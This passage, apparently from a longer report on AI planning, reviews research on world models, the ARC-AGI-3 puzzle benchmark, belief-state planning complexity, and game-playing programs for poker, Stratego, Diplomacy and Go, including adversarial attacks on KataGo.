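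Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied the same weakness in code world models. He took a small board game and added a rule that breaks ties by counting the remaining pieces when a game reaches its move limit. This rule decides 2.5 percent of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. A model without the rule can pass every test drawn from random play, and it was correct for at least 98 percent of the positions the search visited. Yet over 4,800 games, a planner with the incomplete model scored 40.4 percent against a planner with the true rules, compared with 49.5 percent when both had them.

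If a rule comes up in a fraction $r$ of random games, the chance that $N$ test games all miss it is $(1-r)^N$. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the cost of not knowing the rule to get the expected harm:

$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1-r)^N.$$

With $r$ at 2.5 percent, a set of five test games has an 88 percent chance of missing the rule, and a set of 100 has an 8 percent chance. If the rule came up in only one random game in a thousand, cutting the chance of missing it to 5 percent would take about 3,000 games.

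More data did not help the language model. Aguilar Martín left the rule out of the written description and supplied examples instead, including some chosen to show the rule at work. Neither of the two sizes of GPT-5.4 he tried inferred it, though both encoded the rules stated in the description. This supports the bottleneck thesis quite strongly, since completing the description fixed the problem.

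Aguilar Martín built the game to expose this weakness, and he found no such gap in small games with complete rules. In another purpose-built game, replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with one played by a competent planner was enough to make the test reject a faulty model that had previously passed. That planner used the true rules, though, and a defence ministry has no equivalent for war to check its model against. It does have plenty of records from peacetime, but nobody is pushing hard for an advantage then.

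### Games without instructions

By September 2026 there was strong evidence that language models could do more than translate. If they could not, the reply to the bottleneck thesis would be much weaker. The evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player is never told the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the games were designed. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

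The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, gravity and the notion that some things on the screen pursue goals. The developers ran up to a million random actions on each game to make sure that nobody could complete the later levels by chance. They also tried to make every game different from the others and from existing video games.

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Thinking doesn't affect the score, but every key press does, so a program that tries everything does badly. In testing, members of the public with no special experience of puzzles solved every game. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that a later model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43 percent.

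ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on September 3 the model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the model each new frame, passes on its moves and controls how much of its earlier work remains available to it. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

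OpenAI had complained about the standard arrangement in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. With its reasoning retained and its history condensed, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent. This is consistent with people having solved every game, because wasted actions and unfinished levels also lower the score.

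For Astra, memory mattered more than how long it thought:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The lower figure is the right one for comparing companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the many reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because Sol had used the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large increase between two successive models. The higher figure is more informative about whether a machine can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

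With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

In its notes, Astra kept a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of each control and the steps it still had to take. In a separate test where it could also write and run code, it built planning software for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat, then a model of the moving patrols. Another program checked its predictions against the screen. In effect, Astra was writing a code world model for a game that came without written rules.

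This is hard to reconcile with Aguilar Martín's finding that language models translate rules but do not infer them. Astra is a newer model, and it could choose its own experiments, such as pressing a key to see what it does, while the GPT-5.4 models had only the examples they were given. Either difference might explain the contrast.

Practice on similar games may also have helped. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that companies' models had been trained on many puzzles like those in its first two benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. One of Google's models used the benchmark's colour numbering without being given it. The new games are more varied, which makes this kind of preparation harder. Still, the scores alone can't show how much of Astra's skill would carry over to a problem that looked nothing like a puzzle game.

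Even so, T4 is much more plausible after September 2026 than it was in March. In at least one kind of world, a machine can start with no specification and develop a working one in fewer trials than a person needs. ARC Prize describes that world as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and the designers built a solution into every game.

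### Predicting well without finding the law

A learned model can also predict well for the wrong reasons. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained the type of neural network that language models use on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict where the planets would go next. They then trained it a little further to output the force acting on a planet. Its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, even though every orbit in its training data did. The network seems to have learned rules of thumb that worked for its original task.

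Rules of thumb are enough to predict where Mars will be next month, but sending a spacecraft there requires predicting what will happen after an engine burn that appears nowhere in the records. In general, planning requires predictions about actions that nobody has taken yet, and a good record of predicting what happens when nobody interferes is weak evidence that those predictions will be right.

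Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, makes a similar point about development. A model that identifies what makes countries grow is worth more than one that merely predicts which countries will escape poverty, because a government can use the first to change the outcome. (Whether a learned relationship survives the change of policy is the subject of the Lucas critique.)

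Liang also describes a way to tell whether a prediction fails because the model is poor or because the data lack the necessary facts. The *completeness* of a model is

$$\frac{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{Err}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{Err}_{\text{best}}},$$

where $\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}}$ is the error of a naive guess and $\text{Err}_{\text{best}}$ is the smallest error that any model could achieve with the same measurements. Suppose that a naive forecast of a café's orders is off by 10 loaves a day, the bakery's model by 6.2, and the best possible model that uses only the weekday and the weather by 6. The model's completeness is 3.8 divided by 4, or 95 percent. A cleverer algorithm could remove at most 0.2 loaves of error. To do better than that, the bakery would have to measure something else, such as whether the office next door is open.

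Several studies that Liang reviews found that simple economic models were nearly complete in this sense. They predicted how people value simple gambles, and how often people cooperate in a repeated game where each is tempted to exploit the other, about as well as flexible machine learning did. More data might still have given machine learning an advantage. But where a model is nearly complete, the missing-data version of the bottleneck thesis is right, because better reasoning about the same measurements barely improves predictions. Nobody can measure completeness for most strategic decisions, because estimating the lowest possible error requires many observations of nearly identical situations.

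### What success at many goals implies

Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent must contain a model of its environment if it does reasonably well at a wide enough range of goals, including goals that take many steps. Anybody who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can extract that model. Some people hope to avoid the modelling problem with programs that learn which actions work without representing why, but this result means such programs cannot go very far.

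The railway crossing shows how the extraction works. Suppose a program runs the bakery's van and has learned from experience how often the barrier is down, but nobody can inspect its workings. The owner lets it choose between two goals for the next 100 mornings: meeting a lowered barrier on at most $k$ of them, or on more than $k$. The program must commit to one with its first move. If the barrier is down on 20 percent of mornings, the better choice changes from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches 20. A program that succeeded only half as often as the best possible one would still have to switch at some $k$ between 18 and 22. By raising $k$ until the program's choice changes, the owner can estimate the frequency to within about two percentage points, and using more mornings would make the estimate more precise.

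This fits with the planetary experiment, in which Vafa and colleagues' network did well at one task that didn't require the law of gravity. The theorem covers agents that do well at many goals, and rules of thumb can serve all of those goals only if together they amount to a model. An agent that looks only one step ahead falls outside the theorem and may have no model. MuZero is somewhere in between, since its model for each game has to serve only one goal.

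The theorem therefore supports the view that planners need a good model, but it doesn't show how hard that model is to get. Its assumptions also exclude most strategic problems. The environment must have a finite number of states, the agent must see the current state completely, and the probabilities must never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. This holds for a van and a railway crossing, but a company that has gone bankrupt can't return to its earlier states.

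### Cheap trials in a fixed world

MuZero, the code world models and Astra could all return to their environments as often as they liked, with almost no downside, and find them unchanged. Astra needed far fewer trials than MuZero, which weakens premise B3, that somebody has to collect the missing facts at the world's own pace. The pace matters less when a few observations are enough. A government adviser that learned as quickly as Astra would be a great help whenever a few small experiments could settle the question.

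But Astra could learn so quickly partly because a single trial teaches a lot in a deterministic game. If a key opens a door once, it will open it again. The barrier at the bakery's crossing is down on some mornings and up on others, so the owner needs about sixty mornings for even a rough estimate of how often it is down. Choosing experiments cleverly barely helps, because she can observe only one thing, once a day. If the railway changes its timetable after thirty mornings, the first half of her observations may be worthless.

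Strategic moves can't be undone either. To predict how a neighbouring country would respond to a blockade, a ministry could study blockades of other countries in other decades, and a machine would probably learn more from those records than the ministry's staff would. But those blockades would differ from the present case in many ways at once, and the neighbour could study the same records.

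## Hidden information

Solvers have done far better when part of the present state is hidden than when the rules that lead from one state to the next are unknown. Real planners usually face both problems. A ministry planning a blockade does not know how much fuel its neighbour has stored, which is part of the present state, or how the neighbour's leaders would react to running short, which depends on rules nobody has written down.

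Poker is completely specified, although each player sees only part of the state. In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards. Once a player has seen her own, she knows that her opponent holds one of 1,225 possible pairs and that each was equally likely to be dealt. She also knows what the full deck contains, which bets are legal and how hands are ranked.

### Updating a belief

A planner that cannot see the state can keep a belief state, which gives a probability for every state the world might be in. When an observation $o$ arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old probabilities $b(s)$ into new ones:

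$$b'(s) = \frac{P(o|s)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(o|s')\,b(s')}.$$

Suppose the barrier at the bakery's railway crossing is down on one morning in five, and the driver cannot turn back once he has set off for café C. Before he leaves, he listens for a train's horn. He hears one on 90 percent of the mornings when the barrier is down and on 15 percent of the mornings when it is up. If he hears a horn, the probability that the barrier is down rises from 0.2 to

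$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.8} = 0.6.$$

If he hears nothing, it falls to about 0.03. Without the horn, the orders C, B, A and B, C, A both average 60 minutes, counting late deliveries as before. If the driver chooses B, C, A after a horn and C, B, A after silence, he averages about 55 minutes.

A second clue would start from 0.6 or 0.03 instead of 0.2, so the driver can forget the individual clues and remember only the probability. If the state can change between clues, the planner also uses its model to update the probabilities for that change. This requires a list of possible states, a starting probability for each, and the chance of each clue in each state, all of which the bakery has.

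### How hard it is to plan with beliefs

The driver makes one decision after one clue, but a plan with many steps has to cover every series of clues that might arrive. With 30 yes-or-no clues, there are more than a billion possible series. A belief state summarizes each series as a set of probabilities, but, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out, it does not reduce the number of series.

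Researchers have worked out how hard such problems are in the worst case:

| Who plans, and what they see | Horizon | Difficulty of finding the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| One planner who sees the whole state | Finite or infinite | Solvable in polynomial time |
| One planner who sees only clues | Finite | PSPACE-complete |
| One planner who sees only clues | Infinite or indefinite | Undecidable |
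| A team whose members see different clues | Finite | NEXP-complete |

The first two rows come from Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis's 1987 paper, *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any of them, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis considered a fast method for one even less likely than for NP-complete problems such as SAT. Their result allows plans of any length. Restricting the planner to decision rules with a compact description puts the problem in a class that is probably easier, according to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*.

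In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved the third result, that if there is no fixed last step, no program can correctly answer, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. The result doesn't apply to planning problems with a deadline, however distant.

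The fourth row covers teams whose members share a goal but cannot pool what they see, such as two patrols without a radio. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein et al., 2013) shows that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete. This rules out a polynomial-time solution without relying on an unproven conjecture. Each patrol has to plan around what the other may have seen, and they have no common belief state to plan from. If they could freely broadcast every observation, they could plan as a single agent. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) also identifies useful classes of team problems whose special structure allows them to be solved in polynomial time.

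All of these results assume that the planner has the full rules and the correct probabilities, so they concern search. They suggest that even a perfect specification may leave a great deal of searching to do. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that efficient methods probably cannot guarantee even a nearly optimal plan. But solvers handle many large SAT problems without such a guarantee. None of the four rows involves an opponent, who makes the problem different as well as harder.

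### Why chess-style search cannot bluff

In a game with three cards, Alice and Bob each put £1 in the pot. Alice draws an ace or a queen with equal probability, and Bob always has the king. Only Alice sees her card. She can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or she can bet £2. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose the pot, or call by adding £2, in which case the higher card wins the pot.

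Alice should always bet with the ace. If she bets with the queen, she is bluffing, and she wins the £2 in the pot if Bob folds and loses £2 if he calls. The value of bluffing depends on how often Bob calls. That depends on how likely he thinks a bluff is, and therefore on how often Alice bluffs.

If Alice never bluffs, Bob can fold whenever she bets, and over many hands she breaks even. If she always bluffs, he can always call, and she breaks even again. If she bluffs with half of her queens, she wins 50p a hand on average whether he calls or folds. Bob can then work out from Bayes' rule that she has an ace two out of every three times she bets, so calling and folding are equally good for him. Alice has to choose which queens to bluff with at random, because Bob could exploit any pattern he noticed.

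A chess engine always picks the move it scores highest, so in this game it would either always bluff or never bluff, and lose the 50p. A program that guesses the hidden card and then searches as if both players could see it also fails. Whenever it guesses a queen, the simulated Bob sees the queen and calls, so the program never bluffs.

Alice's play with the queen also cannot be analysed separately from her play with the ace. Her bluff works only because she would have made the same bet with an ace. Hidden information creates this difficulty in general, because the best play in one situation can depend on what a player would have done in situations that never arose (Brown and Sandholm, 2018, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*).

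### Regret and public beliefs

Poker programs learn how often to bluff using counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays against itself and keeps a running total for each action in each situation. This total, called regret, is how much more the action would have earned than the program's current mixture of actions.

Suppose Bob folds to 80 percent of bets and Alice bluffs with half of her queens. A bluff earns $0.8 \times £2 - 0.2 \times £2 = £1.20$, checking earns nothing, and her mixture earns 60p. Her regret for betting rises by 60p, and her regret for checking falls by 60p. She then chooses among the actions with positive total regret, in proportion to those totals, so she bluffs more. Bob's regret for calling now grows, so he calls more often, and bluffing stops being profitable. Their strategies may keep cycling, but their average behaviour approaches an equilibrium, a set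 of decision rules in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In this game's equilibrium, Alice bluffs with half of her queens and Bob calls half of her bets.

Real poker is too large to solve this way from start to finish. The two-player no-limit game has about $10^{161}$ decision points. Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus first solved a simplified version that treated similar bets and similar hands alike. During play, it then worked out the later betting rounds in more detail. This again raised the problem of analysing one situation separately.

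Libratus dealt with the problem by starting each search from what both players knew, which was the visible cards and the bets so far. It assigned a probability to every private hand that fitted this public record. This kind of search looks for one decision rule that covers all the hands, so it can weigh Alice's queens against her aces.

The probabilities depend on how the players behaved earlier, and an opponent may not have behaved as expected. Libratus therefore estimated how much each of the opponent's possible hands was worth against its original strategy. It then solved an altered game in which the opponent could take that amount instead of playing on. The new strategy had to work against every possible hand, because otherwise the opponent would play on and exploit the weakness.

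Brown and Sandholm tested this protection on small versions of poker, where they could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win. In one version, a perfect opponent won 41 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand from a program that did no extra search, 397 from one that searched without the protection, and 10 from one that searched with it. More search on a false assumption made the result much worse, as with the general's 1,000 attack plans. But in another version, the unprotected search did better than the protected one.

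### The matches in poker

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player poker over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in it. Each professional was guaranteed $20,000, and they divided another $120,000 according to how well they did. Libratus beat all four, winning an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives its total lead as $1,766,250 in chips.

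Both the professionals and the program could look for weaknesses between sessions. Each night the program computed replies to some of the professionals' most common bet sizes that its simplified game had left out. Search during play also mattered a great deal. Against the strongest earlier program, Libratus's precomputed strategy roughly broke even, while the full version, which added search, won by 63 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Both versions played under the same rules, so this is a clear case of extra search improving results in the real game.

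Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker. Carnegie Mellon University describes two experiments. In one, 13 professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker played 10,000 hands in groups of five against one copy of the program. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* reports that Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand in the first experiment and 0.032 in the second.

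The program played a fixed strategy and did not study its opponents. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm explain that a player who exploits other people's habits becomes exploitable too. *Let's Read*, a commentary on their paper, quotes their estimate that the basic strategy would cost about $144 to compute on rented machines.

### Stratego

Stratego has much more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece attacks or is attacked. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, too many for a program to keep a probability for each, as it can for poker hands.

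DeepMind's DeepNash avoided the difficulty by learning to play without search or explicit beliefs. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it against itself, with a penalty for departing from a reference strategy that kept it from cycling endlessly through strategies. Once its strategy settled, that strategy became the new reference and training continued. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place in the site's rankings.

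DeepNash's opponents on Gravon may not have been the best available. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues note in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that those who remained did not know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including one to four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer.

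Sokota and colleagues built their own program, Ataraxos, and gave Niemeijer a better chance to find its weaknesses. He played 20 games over three weeks, knowing that the program would not adapt to him, and received $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. The games were not independent, because he was learning as he went, but that should have helped him. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played Ataraxos 40 times and won twice.

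Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at similar prices, and DeepNash used about 30 times as many games. Ataraxos also learned through self-play with penalties, but it started with large changes under strong penalties and moved to smaller changes under weaker ones.

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before each move. A second neural network, trained on Ataraxos's own games, generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples arrangements from this network, plays each candidate move forward for up to 40 moves and averages the results. It then shifts its original strategy somewhat towards the moves that did best and draws its move at random from the adjusted probabilities. A move takes a little over a second on one graphics processor.

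Sokota and colleagues measured what each part of this search contributed:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with beliefs suited to an opponent who plays at random | 2148 |
| Search with no penalty for leaving the original strategy | 1733 |

Good beliefs seem to account for more than half of the gain from search, but the exact share is uncertain because the margins of error are wide. Trusting search too much can make play worse. In the last row, without the penalty, the program chose moves that worked well against a copy of itself but badly against other opponents, and it would have done much better without searching.

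Similar methods have worked in other games. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give one another only limited hints, so it resembles the team problems in the last row of the earlier table. Sokota and colleagues' two-player version of Ataraxos averages 24.65 points out of 25 in Hanabi. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a fast strategy game with a partly hidden map, trained in seven days on four graphics processors. The program beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

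### Secrets without starting odds

Premise B2 of the bottleneck argument holds that a model of a war or a market omits or misstates things that decide the outcome. Hidden information alone does not create this problem, because a model can include the possible values of a hidden fact and their probabilities. Solvers can now plan well with such a model even when the number of possibilities is enormous. Anyone who argues that machines can't handle war because it has more hidden information than chess must therefore explain how war's hidden information differs from Stratego's.

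In poker, the starting odds come from a shuffled deck, but Stratego players choose how to arrange their pieces. Ataraxos therefore has to take its starting odds from its own games, as if its opponent arranged pieces the way it does. Human players arrange them differently, though the program still beat them. It could rely on much else about them. They had the same 40 pieces as the program, they wanted to capture its flag, and every arrangement they could choose had the same form as those in its 163 million training games. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

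A defence ministry has no such games to learn from when it must judge whether a neighbour has secretly built a missile. Suppose satellites photograph an unusual convoy, and everyone in the ministry agrees that such a convoy is six times as likely if the missile exists as if it doesn't. An analyst who began with a probability of 5 percent should raise it to 24 percent, and a colleague who began with 50 percent should raise it to 86 percent. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. If a costly defence is worth building only when the probability is above one half, they will recommend opposite plans, and a solver will give each of them the best plan for their own estimate.

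More evidence would bring them closer. After three independent sightings of this kind, they would be at 92 and over 99 percent. In practice, the sightings may not be independent, and the neighbour can influence them. If it would send out decoy convoys just as often without a missile, the photographs tell the ministry nothing. The analysts then disagree about the strength of the evidence as well as the starting odds. (A weapon that nobody has thought of is worse still, because it is not on the list of states at all.)

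Intentions are harder to infer than weapons. In Stratego, both players know what the other wants, so an exposed piece is either a mistake or a trap. A government that withdraws troops from a border might be preparing an attack elsewhere, saving money or trying to make peace. Other governments have to estimate how likely each aim is, because satellite images can't show it.

This supports the missing-data version of the bottleneck thesis, but human strategists also have to start from doubtful odds. Even if a machine's odds were better than those of the ministry's staff, that would be hard to prove, because testing odds requires many similar cases in which the truth eventually came out. Until the machine had such a record, the ministry could use it for robust optimization across the plausible range of starting odds. This requires a lot of search, which Libratus and Ataraxos suggest machines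 can do.

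## Opponents who adapt

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer at Stratego without learning anything about him, although he had three weeks to learn about the program. A program can ignore its opponent in this way only in certain games. In most of politics and business, the right choice depends on what other people will do, and they may change their behaviour once they see what the planner does.

### A strategy that works against anyone

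In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails at the same moment. Alice wins £1 from Bob if the coins match, and he wins £1 from her if they differ. This is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If Alice shows heads with probability $p$ and Bob with probability $q$, her average winnings per round, in pounds, are

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) - p(1-q) - (1-p)q = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

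If she tosses a fair coin, $p$ is one half, so the first factor is zero and she breaks even whatever $q$ is. This is true however skilled Bob is, and even if he knows she is tossing a coin, as long as he can't see how it lands.

A minimax strategy makes a player's worst average result as good as possible. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the average amount that one player can guarantee winning and the other can guarantee losing no more than. The value of matching pennies is zero, and the value of the three-card poker game is 50p a hand to Alice.

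A minimax strategy is safe, but a player who uses it may not profit from an opponent's mistakes. If Bob shows heads 70 percent of the time, Alice could earn 40p a round by always showing heads, but she would lose £1 a round once he noticed and switched to tails. Alice needs a model of Bob to exploit him, but the minimax strategy protects her without one.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a planner doesn't need to know the opponent's character, because the rules and enough search are sufficient. This counts against the view that specification is the bottleneck, since an opponent's character seems like the sort of fact that a model of a conflict would get wrong.

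### Where the guarantee fails

Suppose the bakery and a coffee roaster want to share a market stall. The market opens on Tuesdays and Fridays, and each firm has to book a day without consulting the other. If both choose Tuesday, each earns £100. If both choose Friday, when there are fewer shoppers, each earns £60. If they choose different days, neither earns anything. This is a general-sum game, in which the players' interests at least partly coincide.

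Both firms choosing Tuesday is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Friday, since in either case neither firm would gain by switching alone. The bakery can guarantee itself an average of £37.50, whatever the roaster does, by choosing Tuesday with a probability of three in eight, but that is well below what it would earn in either equilibrium. To do better, it has to know which day the roaster will choose. If the roaster has always gone on Fridays, the bakery should go on Friday too, but it can't learn of that habit from the payoffs.

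With three players, the guarantee can fail even if the winnings add up to zero. Suppose three people each show a coin, and anyone who differs from the other two pays them £1 each. If all three toss fair coins, they break even on average. But if two of them toss one coin in secret and both show the result, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of £1 a round. Nothing she does with her own coin can prevent this, so she needs an ally.

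Equilibria are also harder to find in general-sum games. Linear programming can find one efficiently in a two-player zero-sum game, but finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game is PPAD-complete, even with two players. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast method for finding one. Even with a complete list of equilibria, the bakery would still not know which day to book.

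### Diplomacy with and without human examples

The board game Diplomacy has both difficulties. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 of its 34 supply centres wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, so allies must agree on who attacks and who supports. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders each turn. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and must infer one another's intentions from their moves.

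In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. DORA works much like AlphaZero, but its search looks only one turn ahead. It computes an approximate equilibrium among the orders its network suggests for the players, using running totals of regret as poker programs do. It also tries small changes to its best orders and adds any that would do better to the set it considers.

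DORA scored 87 percent in 26 games against top players in a two-player version, France against Austria, which uses the same map and rules as the full game. After a statistical correction for luck, its score was 78 percent. The players could practise against DORA as much as they liked beforehand.

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. If the two programs were equally good, each copy would score 14.3 percent. Two of the other programs had learned from people. DipNet learned from more than 150,000 human games (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *No Press Diplomacy*), and SearchBot adds search to networks trained on human play.

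| Single program | Six copies of | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |

DORA was better than DipNet, but when playing among DipNets it did less than half as well as SearchBot did. Yet a lone SearchBot had almost no success among DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues infer that self-play had settled on an equilibrium very different from the human one. The last row supports this inference, because the two versions of DORA differed only in the random numbers used in training.

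Another possible explanation is that DORA plays badly in any position unlike those in its training. Even in the two-player game, a program trained to beat a frozen copy of DORA won 86 to 91 percent of the time, depending on how much DORA searched. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and both may be right.

If conventions were the problem, more self-play would not have solved it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argue that even infinite computing power would not ensure that such a program cooperates well with people, who use only a few of the many possible conventions. They started with a network that imitates people and made their new program, Diplodocus, pay a penalty for departing from it. If people choose action $a$ with probability $\tau(a)$, and the program estimates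 its value at $Q(a)$, then after enough calculation the program chooses it with a probability proportional to

$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose people choose one move 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and the rarer move is worth 0.1 more. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the program picks the rarer move 23 percent of the time. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, it picks that move almost every time. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a range of values for $\lambda$, many of them high, and uses a low one for itself. In effect, it expects others to play like people while it plays to win.

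In a 200-game tournament, each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The 62 people ranged from beginners to experts. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) introduced Cicero, which plays the full game, including negotiation. It infers the other players' intentions from their messages and writes its own messages to further its plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who had played more than once. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people. Cicero again outplayed them but was poor at persuasion and deception, so its success seems to come more from tactics than from communication.

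These results support the missing-data version of the bottleneck thesis, because a program that knew the rules perfectly and searched extensively still lacked facts about people. They also support premise T4 of the transfer argument, because programs that learned those facts from records of human games beat most of the people they played. But a foreign ministry would have far fewer records to learn from.

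### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, so a minimax strategy exists. A program trained by self-play learns only an approximation of that strategy, which can be poor in positions that never arise when it plays itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such places in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Self-play programs use their own network to predict an opponent's replies, but the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

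The first adversary got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented early passes, and that adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary against the repaired program. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before it loses the ring.

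When KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which already made it much stronger than any human, this adversary won 97 percent of games. Extra search helped, but even with ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Amateurs easily beat the adversary, yet it beats KataGo. KataGo beats every professional, and the professionals would beat the adversary. The rating formula behind premise T3 puts all players on a single scale, so it cannot represent this cycle. Small advantages over ordinary opponents may add up as the formula predicts and still disappear against someone who has studied the program.

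People can do this without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He still won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary gradually stopped winning, but a retrained version soon won 47 percent of its games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different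 kind of neural network, in case the usual kind judged groups of stones too locally. New adversaries beat all of them a good deal of the time:

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games lost to a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
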